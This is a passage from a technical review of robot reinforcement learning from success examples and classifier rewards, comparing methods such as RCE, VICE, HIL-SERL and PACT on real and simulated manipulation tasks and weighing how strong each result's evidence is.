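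Nasiriany and colleagues trained one policy for many such distributions and relabelled old experience, so that steps taken towards one goal also taught the robot about others. They report that it did significantly better than earlier methods on robot manipulation tasks with new goal distributions, and that it learned faster than solving each task separately. A goal state can't express these tasks, so the results show that the limitation matters on such tasks, but not how common they are. The comparison with separate learning also includes the benefit of sharing data between tasks, which doesn't depend on how a person states the goal.

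Eysenbach and colleagues object to fitting a distribution to the examples and using it as the reward. A state can have high probability among the examples because it usually counts as a success, but also because the person visited it often. In the earlier example of the two shelves, this reward is always higher for the high shelf, even in the history where the low one was the better choice.

### A goal-reaching method on the pushing task

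The most direct numerical comparisons come from an early stage of the RCE project. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) had trained a classifier to predict whether an observation comes from the robot's future, then used Bayes' rule to turn its predictions into estimates of how likely the robot is to reach a given goal state. RCE does something similar, but with a set of successes instead of one goal.

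The same three researchers first tried to solve example-based control by modifying C-learning to use success examples. On the Meta-World pushing task, the modified method earned an average return of about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for RCE, which means it moved the puck about a third as far towards the goal. They designed RCE from scratch because of this result.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the gap in scores suggests. The RCE paper describes the experiments as initial and gives figures for only one task. The researchers had reason to keep improving RCE but not the adapted method, which they had abandoned. RCE's score on pushing also depends heavily on its ten-step targets, and the paper doesn't mention whether the adapted method had them. Most importantly, both methods learned from success examples, so the test doesn't show whether a robot with one goal state would do worse than a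 robot with many examples.

Changing only the number of examples would come closer to answering that, and Eysenbach and colleagues did this for RCE. On drawer opening, one example worked about as well as 200, so a set had no measurable advantage over a single goal state. On pushing, they needed about 20 examples to match the full set. That could be because the target area allows many final positions, or because a classifier needs more than a few positive examples to train on. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

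The image task with objects of varying size would have been a better test of success examples against goal images, because the robot can never reproduce an earlier picture exactly. But every method compared with RCE on that task also learned from success examples. RCE's success therefore shows that it can generalise beyond its pictures, but not that a robot given a single goal image would have failed.

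Goal-reaching methods have also improved since 2021. Nobody appears to have compared a recent one, such as the single-goal learner in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, with RCE, SQIL or VPACE on the same tasks.

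## Real robots that learned from success examples alone

In 2018, VICE took 10 million environment steps to learn a simulated pushing task. At the pace of the Sawyer arm that learned to drape a cloth, that many steps would take more than two months of continuous running. Singh and colleagues cut the requirement to between 6,000 and 25,000 steps, which let them test success examples on a real arm that learned from a camera.

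### Pushing, draping and shelving

A colour picture of the scene was the arm's only input. The learner didn't receive the joint angles or the position of the gripper. There were three tasks:

- push a mug until it stands completely within a coaster, from varying starting positions
- lay a cloth over a box without crumpling it, starting with the cloth already in the gripper
- slide a book into an empty slot on a shelf, starting with the book in the gripper at varying positions

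Singh and colleagues compared four learners, using 80 success examples per task. The table gives the success rate of each final policy over ten trials. Besides the success examples, RAQ uses a person's answers, VICE uses failure examples, and VICE-RAQ uses both.

| Task | Environment steps | Robot time | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push mug | 6,200 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
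| Drape cloth | 25,000 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Place book | 19,000 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

VICE-RAQ was the only learner to succeed on all three tasks. On pushing, each policy had only ten trials, so the gap between 100% and 60% may be partly luck. If the two policies were equally good, 16 successes in 20 trials would split that unevenly about 9% of the time.

The gaps between 0% and 100% are too large to be chance differences between trials, but they could be due to chance differences between training runs. Singh and colleagues don't report how many times they trained each method on the robot. In their simulations, the results of VICE and RAQ varied a lot between random seeds, while those of VICE-RAQ varied much less by the end of training.

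The VICE column is the closest to a test of success examples alone, and it shows one task solved, one solved some of the time and one failed. The failure, on pushing, is odd because VICE had solved the simulated version with every seed. One likely reason is that the real arm had much less practice. In the simulated pushing task, VICE-RAQ took 25,000 steps between questions, four times as many as in the real arm's whole training run. On the real arm, a person answered a question every 250 steps, so VICE-RAQ's success on pushing owed much more to those answers.

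### Which pictures the person labelled

On the real arm, as in simulation, the program asked the person about the highest-scoring picture since the last question. It did so every 250 steps, or every 500 for the cloth.

Suppose the mug task has produced three new pictures. The classifier gives 0.93 to a mug overhanging the edge of the coaster, 0.48 to a mug beside the coaster and 0.02 to a mug at the far end of the table. Singh and colleagues would have a person label the 0.93 picture, while the usual rule would choose the 0.48 picture because the classifier is least sure of it.

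The reward is the logarithm of the score, so the overhanging mug gets −0.07 and the mug beside the coaster gets −0.73. The policy will keep returning to the overhanging mug, so if that score is wrong, the robot will keep practicing a failure. An error on the 0.48 picture matters less because the lower reward gives the robot less incentive to return there. Failures are also common, so a question about a likely success is less often wasted. However, if the classifier gives a low score to a real success, the rule will probably never show that picture to the person.

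In RAQ, a "no" becomes a new failure example and lowers the score of similar pictures. In VICE-RAQ, only a "yes" has any effect, and it keeps VICE from counting a success as a failure.

Suppose the mug first lands on the coaster at step 5,000. VICE treats the picture from that step as one of 5,000 failures. After a "yes", the picture is also one of 81 success examples. If the classifier's training data is then drawn equally from the two sets, the picture will be labeled a success about 60 times as often as it is labeled a failure.

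RAQ, which uses answers without VICE's failures, did better than VICE alone on pushing but worse on the bookshelf task. Singh and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A shortage of answers doesn't seem to explain it, because RAQ had about the same ratio of answers to steps on both tasks. On the bookshelf task it had only 75 answers for 19,000 steps, which may have left many states that the classifier never learned to reject.

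### The cloth and the hand-written reward

Singh and colleagues used the cloth-draping task to argue that complex real tasks need a reward learned from images. Their evidence is the baseline described earlier, whose reward depended on how near the gripper was to a target position, not on the cloth. The baseline learned a straight path, which they report cannot drape the cloth.

Moving straight to the target was the best choice under the reward the robot had. If the gripper starts 30 centimetres from the target and moves 3 centimetres per step, the distances after each step of the straight path add up to 135. A path that spends five steps going around at a distance of 30 centimetres before heading in adds up to 285, so its total penalty is about twice as large. A camera would not have changed this, because the reward would still not have depended on the cloth. The poor reward therefore explains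 the failure better than the lack of camera images does.

So the method beat a weak engineered reward. Someone who knew the gripper had to take a curved path could have rewarded it for passing through two or three points along the way, and that might have draped the cloth without any measurement of the cloth itself. Singh and colleagues reasonably say that rewards for cloth and other soft objects are extremely difficult to design, but they didn't try a better one, and the robot experiments had no sparse-reward or demonstration baseline.

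The cloth task was also the easiest for the example-based methods, since all but the frozen classifier reached 100%. Still, 80 pictures were enough for the robot to learn to drape a cloth without anyone writing code to recognise a draped one.

Singh and colleagues also call their training times very efficient compared with earlier work, including methods that had the true reward. The earlier projects used different tasks and equipment, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the time saved came from the success examples.

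### The bookshelf and the goal image

Singh and colleagues used the bookshelf task to argue against goal images, because a goal image can show the book in only one of the empty slots. Their success examples showed the book in different slots, and the trained robot usually chose the nearest one. In the two runs they illustrate, the book started on different sides and ended in different slots.

Without a goal-image baseline, though, the case for success examples over goal images rests on the definition of the task. The case is sound if the goal-image robot must reproduce a single picture exactly. But the reported success rate couldn't have shown the advantage, because a robot that always carried the book to the left-hand slot would also score 100% if it could get there from every start. The difference would appear in the number of steps per trial, or in trials where the slot shown in the picture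 was already filled, but Singh and colleagues report neither.

As a middle option between one picture and a classifier, a person could give a goal-reaching robot one picture of each slot and let it pursue whichever was closer. The examples already covered the slots that the robot used, so the experiment doesn't show whether the goal of "any empty slot" would extend to a slot that no example had shown.

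RAQ and the frozen classifier had the same 80 pictures but never placed the book, so success on this task depended a good deal on how the learner turned the pictures into a reward.

### VPACE on a drawer and a door

In 2024, Ablett and colleagues tested VPACE on a real Panda arm. It learned the drawer task described earlier in about 100 minutes and learned to open a door in about 200 minutes (roughly 50,000 steps). They made 50 examples for each main task and each auxiliary task by moving the arm by hand to a few successful positions. SQIL, the only other method they ran on the robot, solved neither task.

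These tasks were simpler than "opening a door" suggests. A printed marker gave the robot the position of the drawer or door, so it didn't learn from images. For the drawer, the gripper could move only along a line, starting about 25 centimetres from the handle. For the door, it could move in a plane, starting somewhere in a 20-centimetre square. In both tasks it could also open and close its fingers.

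Restricting the gripper to a fixed line removes much of the exploration problem. In the Meta-World drawer task, the learner with a dense reward got stuck because it had to find a way over the handle, which a gripper on a suitable line doesn't need to do. An engineer could probably have opened this drawer with a short script that moves the gripper forward, closes the fingers and pulls back. The experiment is therefore more useful as a check that example-based learning works on hardware than as evidence that other methods would fail.

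The program also used the marker to end an episode and start a new one as soon as the drawer or door was fully open. The learner never received this signal, but it affected the data. Without it, the robot could have stayed at the open drawer for the rest of a 200-second episode and stored those steps with the reward for failure. Anyone who repeated the experiment without the marker would lose the early ending as well as the position reading.

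The marker would have made a dense reward easy to write, for example by rewarding each centimetre of drawer travel. Ablett and colleagues didn't test one on the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples work better than dense rewards. As in simulation, the comparison with SQIL is uneven because SQIL had no reaching or grasping examples. The comparison supports the claim that auxiliary tasks help, on two tasks where the robot had to close its fingers in the right place before pulling could work.

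To make the arm gentler, Ablett and colleagues also cut its stiffness to a third, halved its force limit and reset the scene after each collision. They warn that hours of free exploration may be unacceptable around delicate objects.

### Hands that practise unattended

Few later studies have trained a real robot on success examples without demonstrations. The two clearest, from 2020 and 2022, use robot hands, and a third, from 2023, comes close. Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, co-authored all three, as well as VICE, VICE-RAQ, SQIL and RCE, so VPACE is the only one of these robot results from a separate group.

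In the 2019 experiments, a person had to reset the scene by hand between attempts. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) tried to eliminate these manual resets in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. They used one camera and a three-fingered robotic hand with nine joints, which had to turn a valve to a given angle or slide four beads on a rod so that two ended up at each end. They collected 200 pictures of the finished state for each task, which took under an hour, and then let the hand train without intervention.

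When plain VICE trains without resets, the reward is highest if the hand leaves the valve at its target once it gets there, so the robot gathers a lot of experience at the goal and very little anywhere else. In simulation, this produced policies that looked good during training but did badly from new starting positions.

Zhu and colleagues added a second policy whose only reward was for reaching unfamiliar states. The two policies took turns, with the first trying to finish the task and the second then disturbing the result to create a new starting point. The researchers tested the valve from eight angles spaced 45 degrees apart and counted a trial as a success if it ended within 15 degrees of the target. With the disturbances, the hand succeeded from nearly every start on both tasks, while VICE alone failed from most of them. Learning took about 5 hours on one task and 17 on the other, although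 the paper's captions disagree about which task took longer.

They also ran one of the rare comparisons with a dense reward, in simulation and with numerical positions. The hand had to move a loose object to a target position and angle. With resets, it needed about 700,000 steps to get close using VICE and about 200,000 using a hand-written reward based on the remaining distance. Without resets, it needed about 1 million and 500,000. These numbers are approximate and come from three seeds, but they give a rough measure of how much extra training VICE needs when somebody can write a good reward.

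Xu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Dexterous Manipulation from Images*, trained a four-fingered hand with 16 joints, mounted on a Sawyer arm, to scrub a plate with a brush, fit a hose connector onto a peg and hook a rope onto a handle. Like VPACE, their system splits each task into smaller ones, each with its own examples. The hose task was split into reach, grasp, flip up and insert, with 300 pictures for each.

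The person also labelled which sub-task should follow each state in the examples. A network trained on those labels picked a new sub-task every 100 steps. If the hand dropped the connector, the network could send it back to grasping without human help.

After about 18 hours of unattended practice, the hand performed each part of the brush task at least 80% of the time. After 36 hours, it hooked the rope in about 95% of attempts and inserted the hose in about 80%. These skills are harder than any in the 2019 or 2024 experiments, because the hand had to find, grasp and reorient an object using cameras and its own joint readings. However, a 31-centimetre rope kept each object within reach. Xu and colleagues found that picking up an object from any location was still too hard for their method.

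Dividing the work into sub-tasks was important. On the hose and hook tasks, Xu and colleagues also trained a version with only two learned tasks. For the hose, one covered grasping and flipping up the connector, and the other covered insertion. For the hook, one covered everything from grasping to hooking, and the other covered unhooking. The two-task version never learned to flip up or insert the hose connector, even though they had programmed the reaching part by hand to make the task easier. This result, from a real hand that learned from pictures, agrees with the simulated VPACE results on auxiliary tasks. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their system with demonstrations or a hand-written reward on the robot.

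*REBOOT* (Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues, 2023) is the borderline case, because it used demonstrations to teach the hand to pick up dropped objects, which removed the need for the rope. Each demonstration took about 30 seconds, and the whole set took less than two hours. The harder skill, turning an object within the hand to match a set of 400 pictures, had no demonstrations because people find it difficult to control four fingers remotely.

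Hu and colleagues also filled half of every training batch with experience from earlier tasks. On a three-pronged object, the robot hand reached 80% success about twice as fast as one trained from scratch, which also reached 80% eventually. The speedup therefore depends on having already trained the robot on something similar.

More recent work keeps the classifier but brings back human guidance for the main task. In *PAKT* (2026), people teach a robot four assembly tasks, including fitting a computer memory module, by physically guiding it. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever a success classifier's score passes 0.85.

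## Real robots that combine success classifiers with demonstrations and corrections

The assembly robot in *PAKT* learned with a method that several groups have adopted since 2024. A person labels pictures of successes and failures, and a classifier trained on them gives the robot a reward of 1 or 0. The robot then practises with about 20 demonstrations in its training data and a person ready to correct it. Success examples still define the task, but the demonstrations and corrections show the robot how to do it, so this is no longer example-based control. A high success rate from such a system is weak evidence of how well success examples work unless somebody has also tested the system without the demonstrations and corrections.

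### The recipe step by step

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of this combination. Its system, HIL-SERL, learns tasks such as pushing a memory card (RAM) into its slot on a computer's motherboard. Two cameras on the robot's wrist film the slot, and the program crops each image to the relevant area and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels.

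Next, the operator steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that pushes and twists in any direction, and clicks a button when the card is in. The program labels the pictures from those moments as successes and the rest as failures. A typical set has 200 successes and 1,000 failures and takes about five minutes to collect.

The classifier starts from ResNet-10, a small image network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers add two layers on top and train for 100 iterations. The classifier was 97% accurate on the memory card task and 95% to 99% accurate on the others. If it makes a particular kind of mistake, the operator collects more pictures of similar cases.

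This is close to the frozen classifier that scored 0% on all three of Singh and colleagues' real tasks in 2019. But now the image network is pretrained, a person deliberately collects the confusing failures, and the demonstrations keep the robot near states the classifier has seen. None of the experiments below shows which of these changes mattered most.

The program then turns the classifier's score into a yes or no. With PAKT's cut-off of 0.85, scores of 0.02 and 0.3 both give no reward. The robot loses the partial reward that probably helped VICE-RAQ on the harder simulated tasks, but it also can't gain reward by drifting towards states that look only slightly more like success. On grasping tasks, HIL-SERL's reward also includes a small penalty for opening or closing the gripper.

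Demonstrations provide the missing guidance. The operator records 20 to 30 of them and stores them in a separate replay buffer. Half of every training batch comes from that buffer and half from the robot's own experience. Because each demonstration ends in a success, the Q-function learns from rewards before the robot has earned any.

Finally, the robot practises while the operator watches. When it gets stuck or seems about to fail, the operator takes over with the SpaceMouse for a few steps and then lets go. The program stores these corrections in both the demonstration buffer and the second buffer, but stores the robot's own steps only in the second. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the second holds 20,000, a corrected step is used in training about eleven times as often as one the robot chose itself.

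The operator corrects often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this makes the value estimates too high and training unstable.

### SERL: demonstrations without corrections

HIL-SERL grew out of a software package that used the same learning algorithm but had no corrections. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested the package on a Panda arm with 20 demonstrations per task, and the policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each of three tasks. They also trained a policy only to copy 100 demonstrations. The last column is calculated from the ratios they report for that policy.

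| Task | Source of the reward | Robot time | Success after reinforcement learning | Success after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a connector into a circuit board | Gripper position | 20 minutes | 100% | About 10% |
| Press a cable into a clip | Success classifier | 31 minutes | 100% | About 20% |
| Move an object between two bins | Success classifier | 105 minutes for two policies | 100% | About 59% |

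The second policy in the bin task moved the object back again, so that nobody had to reset the scene.

The connector task is the only one in this family of systems with a reward based on position. The researchers could write the reward by hand because the gripper holds the connector rigidly, so the gripper's position shows whether the connector is in. It was also the fastest task to learn, but this doesn't show that a position reward is better than a classifier, because the tasks differ and the connector's starting region was a quarter the size of the cable's. Training the connector task again with a classifier would have settled this, but the paper has no such run.

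Researchers at the University of Washington, where two of the SERL authors work, set up the SERL package on their own robot arm in under three hours. With 20 demonstrations and 19 minutes of training, their robot learned to insert a 3D-printed peg and then succeeded in 100 of 100 trials.

Luo and colleagues also list five earlier systems for similar insertion tasks. The three without demonstrations used dense rewards and had success rates from 52% to 100%. The other two used 25 or 30 demonstrations with a sparse reward and had success rates between 77% and 99.8%. The researchers warn that the equipment and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the systems come from different years.

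### HIL-SERL against copying the same data

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on harder tasks, several of which need two arms. The most relevant comparison is with HG-DAgger, an imitation method that also starts from demonstrations and lets a person take over, but trains the policy to copy the person's actions and uses no reward. The researchers gave both methods the same number of episodes and tried to match the number of corrections, so the main difference is HIL-SERL's reinforcement learning and its reward.

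| Task | Robot hours | Environment steps | Success of the imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 32,000 | 29% |
| Fit solid-state drive | 1 | 21,000 | 79% |
| Pick up and plug in USB cable | 2.5 | 50,000 | 26% |
| Press cable into clip | 1.25 | 28,000 | 95% |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 31,000 | 77% |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 36,000 | 79% |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 18,000 | 35% |
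| Fit car dashboard panel | 2 | 36,000 | 41% |
| Hand object from arm to arm | 2.5 | 43,000 | 79% |
| Fit timing belt on pulleys | 6 | 108,000 | 2% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Flip object in a pan | 1 | 25,000 | 46% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of every task in the table. A policy with a true success rate of 97% would succeed in 100 straight trials about one time in twenty, so the true rates could be slightly, but not much, below 100%. HIL-SERL also averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policy. Discounting favours quick success, while imitation doesn't train a policy to move faster than the person it copies.

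The imitation method came close on the cable clip but almost always failed on the timing belt, which bends unpredictably while one arm threads it and the other moves a tensioner. The reward therefore seems to help most when the robot has to react to how the object moves. The baseline is weaker for the last two tasks because corrections are impractical when the robot is whipping or flipping something. The researchers instead trained plain copying policies on 50 and 200 demonstrations.

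Eleven of the twelve policies were trained with rewards from a success classifier. In the Jenga task, a person judged each attempt at the end instead, giving a sparse reward without classifier error. Human judgment worked as well there as the classifiers did on the other tasks, but no task was tested with both.

The starting positions varied by only a few centimetres, and not at all in three of the tasks. Luo and colleagues say they didn't test the policies in unstructured environments, so the 100% success rate on the motherboard bench can't be used to predict how the same robot would do in a kitchen.

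### Taking away demonstrations and corrections

Luo and colleagues also tested three of these tasks without human corrections. In one version, the robot had no demonstrations either. In another, it had 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20.

| What the robot had besides its reward | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Pan flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
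| The full recipe | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The method in the first row is the closest this work comes to learning from a success classifier alone, and it failed on every task. This result doesn't extend to example-based control in general, because the reward had a threshold, so the robot got no partial credit, and it had no auxiliary tasks to bring it near the goal. The robots that learned to drape a cloth or open a drawer from success examples also had easier tasks.

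In the second row, the version without corrections had ten times as many demonstrations and still failed completely on the dashboard panel, so more demonstrations evidently don't replace corrections on that task. A correction starts from wherever the robot has gone wrong, whereas a demonstration shows the person's path. The pan flip is different because a person can't usefully steer the arm during a flip, and demonstrations and practice were enough for that task.

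Changing how the robot used the 200 demonstrations made a large difference on some tasks. Luo and colleagues tried three other methods that combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning:

- IBRL, which chooses between the actions of a copying policy and a learning one, reached 75% on the memory card and 95% on the flip, but 0% on the dashboard.
- Residual RL, which learns adjustments to a copying policy, reached 97% on the flip and 0% on the other two.
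- DAPG, the 2017 method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, reached 8%, 18% and 72% on the card, the dashboard and the flip.

On the dashboard, none of the methods that went without corrections got past 35%, and that was plain copying.

The researchers never tested corrections without demonstrations. An operator who takes over for long stretches early in training is in effect giving demonstrations, so the initial 20 might be unnecessary. The researchers also didn't replace the classifier on any of the three tasks, so the table doesn't show how much the final performance depends on a good one.

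SERL, the older system, learned to insert a connector perfectly from 20 demonstrations without corrections, whereas memory card insertion reached only 48% success from 200. The card may be harder to insert because it can tilt in the gripper if the robot pushes slightly too hard. But the connector task also had the position reward, which avoids the errors of an image classifier, and that could explain part of the gap.

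### Robot hands

The same method without corrections has been much less successful with a robot hand. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dexterous Hand Manipulation via Efficient Imitation-Bootstrapped Online Reinforcement Learning*, taught an arm with a six-jointed hand to pick up four objects. Each action is twelve numbers, six for the arm and six for the fingers. An operator wearing gloves that track finger movement recorded 31 to 40 demonstrations per object. The researchers labelled frames from replays of those recordings to train the classifier, which was 95% to 99% accurate. They describe no human corrections.

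IBORL first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy, while a second term in the training loss keeps it near the demonstrated actions. The strength of that term depends on λ, the share of recorded states in which the Q-function rates the original copying policy's action above the current policy's. If the copying policy's action is rated higher in 96 of 128 states, λ is 0.75 and training is mostly imitation. As the current policy becomes better than the copying policy, λ falls towards zero and training relies mainly on the reward.

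| Object | Training time | Copying alone | SERL | IBORL without the second term | IBORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 59 minutes | 70% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Cube | 72 minutes | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Barcode scanner | 41 minutes | 80% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Soft doll | 42 minutes | 95% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 40 trials. The abstract describes the success rate as almost 100%, but the average of the last column is 92%.

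Without the second term (fifth column), the hand began to shake during training, swept the cup away and knocked the scanner over. It then never finished the task, so the classifier never gave a reward and the policy didn't recover. Even a policy that could already pick up the cup 70% of the time lost that ability, because a Q-function that has barely begun to learn is a poor guide for updating the policy. The doll task still worked despite the shaking, because the doll is soft and needs no precise finger movement.

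SERL failed on all four objects although it also uses demonstrations. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the action space, which is reasonable but untested. They ran SERL themselves on a kind of robot it wasn't built for, and the earlier dispute over SQIL shows how much a baseline's results can depend on its settings. They didn't compare against HIL-SERL, whose corrections might have helped the hand succeed.

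They also compared IBORL with ACT, an imitation method that predicts a series of actions at once, uses a more powerful network and has no success classifier. ACT matched IBORL on the cube and needed about 20 fewer steps. On the cup, the two had similar success rates, but IBORL took half as many steps. Reinforcement learning therefore beat the simple copying policy by a wide margin, while its main advantage over ACT was speed on the cup.

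### Better tools for the person correcting the robot

Since corrections matter so much, several groups have tried to make them easier to give. In *HACTS*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a small replica of the robot arm from 3D-printed parts and $220 worth of motors. While the robot moves on its own, the motors keep the replica in the same pose, so the robot doesn't jump to a new position when the operator presses a foot pedal and grabs the replica to take over.

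One test used the HIL-SERL recipe, including the classifier trained on 200 successes and about 1,000 failures. The task was to close a bin that could stand anywhere and face any direction. After 10 minutes of copying 20 demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 50% of trials. After 45 more minutes of practice with corrections, it succeeded in 80%, and the average attempt fell from 32 steps to 19.

Those rates come from ten trials each. If the two policies were equally good, 13 successes in 20 trials would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The study also did not run reinforcement learning without corrections or with a SpaceMouse, so the improvement can't be credited to the replica arm. The corrections grew longer at first, as the policy got worse while the Q-function was learning, and later shortened to fewer than six steps, or about half a second.

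HACTS has better evidence about corrections in a test without any reward. Xu and colleagues trained ACT on 50 demonstrations plus 50 corrected runs, and separately on 100 demonstrations. In situations where the first policy had failed, the corrected version succeeded more often on all three tasks:

| Task | 100 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations and 50 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Press a switch to open a box | 40% | 50% |
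| Put a steamed bun in a steamer | 60% | 80% |
| Turn a mug upright | 40% | 70% |

With the objects in new places, the demonstrations alone gave 0% on every task and the mixture gave 30% to 50%. The operator had collected the corrections in those new places and the demonstrations elsewhere, so demonstrations from the new places might have helped just as much.

In PAKT, the operator corrects the robot by pushing its arm by hand instead of using a SpaceMouse. Holding a button pauses the policy during the correction. Someone moving an arm by hand can easily produce a motion that the policy could never repeat, so the program applies the policy's speed and acceleration limits to the operator's motion too. It stores the action after applying the limits, because trimming the action later would pair one command with the result of another.

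PAKT needed 62% to 86% fewer corrections than HIL-SERL across four insertion and assembly tasks, including the assembly of a tray for a data-centre computer. Part of the reduction came from a better motor controller. When both input devices used the same controller, guiding by hand cut the number of corrections by 34% to 64% and the time spent on the first demonstrations by 8% to 22%. The final success rates were similar. One trained operator gave all the demonstrations and corrections, and only the memory-card task was repeated over five random seeds. *PAKT* also cites a study of 20 people programming an industrial robot, in which a gamepad took longer than guiding the arm by hand but produced shorter paths and lower forces, so the best device may depend on the job.

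### Giving less credit for the steps before a rescue

Robots can also need fewer corrections if they learn more from each one. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify a flaw in how HIL-SERL assigns credit for success. If the robot wanders off, a person takes over, and the task succeeds 30 steps after the wandering, the success reward passes back through those steps, discounted by γ = 0.97 at each. The wandering can then be credited with a value of about 0.40, so the robot learns to favor a mistake that a person had to correct.

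Their method, PACT, uses a small progress model to look for such mistakes. The model is trained on the robot's existing 20 demonstrations with time as the label, so frame 40 of a 100-frame demonstration counts as 40% done. When the estimated progress falls by more than a set margin shortly before a person takes over, PACT marks that stretch as suspect.

The takeover also shows which action the person preferred. Suppose the Q-function gives 0.50 to the robot's action at that moment and 0.42 to the person's. This order is wrong by 0.08, so PACT lowers the training targets for the suspect stretch by up to 0.08, with the largest cut at the end. If the Q-function already rates the person's action higher, the targets don't change. A further term moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the one that prompted the takeover.

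Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on a six-jointed arm, with 20 demonstrations per task. The reward was sparse and came at the end of an attempt. The table lists the figure for HIL-SERL first, then the one for PACT.

| Task | Success rate | Share of steps under human control | Training minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 85% → 95% | 43.6% → 19.1% | 23 → 21 |
| Insertion | 73% → 90% | 45.3% → 32.5% | 52 → 30 |
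| Pick | 67% → 95% | 35.8% → 26.1% | 75 → 47 |
| Pick and place | 55% → 70% | 54.9% → 36.6% | 111 → 95 |
| Assembly | 10% → 62.5% | 56.0% → 47.2% | 143 → 122 |
| Average | 58% → 82.5% | 47.1% → 32.3% | 81 → 63 |

If people steered for the stated share of the training time, the average task took about 40 minutes of steering with HIL-SERL and 24 with PACT. On the assembly task, however, a person still controlled the arm for nearly an hour. The operator also has to watch the rest of the run, so the shorter training time reduces that work too.

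HIL-SERL averaged 58% in the PACT comparison, after reaching 100% on every task in its own paper. The two papers used different tasks, arms and training times. HIL-SERL trained for an hour and a half on the memory card task in 2024, but for only 52 minutes on the insertion task in the PACT comparison. With more training it might have caught up, in which case PACT's advantage would be speed more than final performance. The result is still a useful correction to the 2024 numbers, because another group ran the recipe on its own robot and got much worse results.

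### Scoring progress instead of success

All of these systems need so much help because their reward gives no signal until the task is done. A learned reward for partial progress could provide some of that help automatically. PACT's progress model estimates how far along the robot is, but Liu and colleagues use it only to find mistakes. Using it as a reward would be a problem because it assumes that a demonstration advances steadily. A two-second pause by the operator counts as progress, and a robot that found a quicker route might get a low score for leaving the demonstrated one.

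A more general option is a vision-language model, which learns from pictures together with text. *VLAC* (2025), for example, scores a robot's progress on many different tasks. In principle, such a model removes the need to collect 1,200 labelled pictures for each new task. But collecting those pictures takes about five minutes, while the corrections can take most of an hour, so a model that replaced only the classifier would save the operator little time. To save much more, it would also have to guide exploration well enough to replace the corrections.

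Tsao and colleagues rewarded the robot for resembling its own past successful episodes, and relied on the simulator to detect each success. On a real arm, a task-specific classifier could do that, so the two methods could be combined. The 0% results for robots without human data suggest that the first successes would still have to come from demonstrations or corrections.

One group could decide between these rewards by testing them all on the same robot and task, with the same demonstrations and rules for corrections. The test would compare a thresholded classifier, the classifier's raw score, a general progress model and, where possible, a position-based reward. The SERL, HIL-SERL, HACTS and IBORL papers don't include such a test.

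The choice of task would matter, because the classifier recipe already reaches 100% success on the memory card. A richer reward could only save time or corrections there. PACT's assembly task leaves far more room for improvement, since HIL-SERL reached 10% success on it after more than two hours.

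## How many success examples are needed and how much human work they cost

The classifier recipe uses 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of failure for each task, while RCE learned to open a simulated drawer from a single example. Part of that gap comes from differences in the tasks and the robots' inputs, and some of the rest comes from how researchers count, because a few seconds of video can supply dozens of "examples". Using few examples doesn't guarantee little human work, since on most of the real arms, resetting and watching the robot took far longer than preparing its examples.

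### Training with fewer examples

Eysenbach and colleagues gave RCE 200 examples per task in their 2021 benchmark, then repeated three tasks with smaller sets. RCE did about as well with 100 examples on reaching, 20 on pushing and 1 on opening the drawer. They ran five seeds for each set size but plotted only the average, which can hide an occasional failed run. They did not try smaller sets on bin picking or hammering, where every other method failed, so the small numbers come from the benchmark's easier tasks.

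Larger sets might not have helped. In another test, they replaced the examples every 100,000 training iterations, so the learner saw many more than 200 different successes, but its performance stayed the same. They also tried several techniques that make it harder for a network to memorise its data, such as adding noise to the inputs, and these generally helped only a little. If RCE had been memorising its 200 examples, both changes should have helped more.

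Ablett and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 on two of the hardest Panda tasks, supplying 200, 100 or 10 examples for the main task and for each auxiliary task. On Insert, where the arm fits a block into a tight slot, VPACE did slightly worse with 100 examples. It performed much worse with 10, although on Unstack-Stack it still beat every other method by a wide margin.

Adding random noise to the success examples improved performance slightly with 200 examples and more noticeably with smaller sets. The program adds noise to each number in the state, with a tenth of that number's spread across the examples. If the gripper's height varies by about 2 centimetres, the noise is about 2 millimetres. A number that never varies gets no noise. This matters on Insert, where the block is in exactly the same position in every example and a shift of a millimetre would show the learner a block that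 doesn't fit the slot.

Those VPACE tests used coordinates, as did RCE's pushing and drawer tasks. Learning from camera images may take far more examples, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. In 2019, Singh and colleagues wrote that VICE usually used around 50,000 success examples to learn from images, but elsewhere in the same paper they said it needed up to several thousand. The original VICE experiments used 1,000 to 10,000 examples for tasks with images, while Singh and colleagues' own version solved simulated pushing from ten images.

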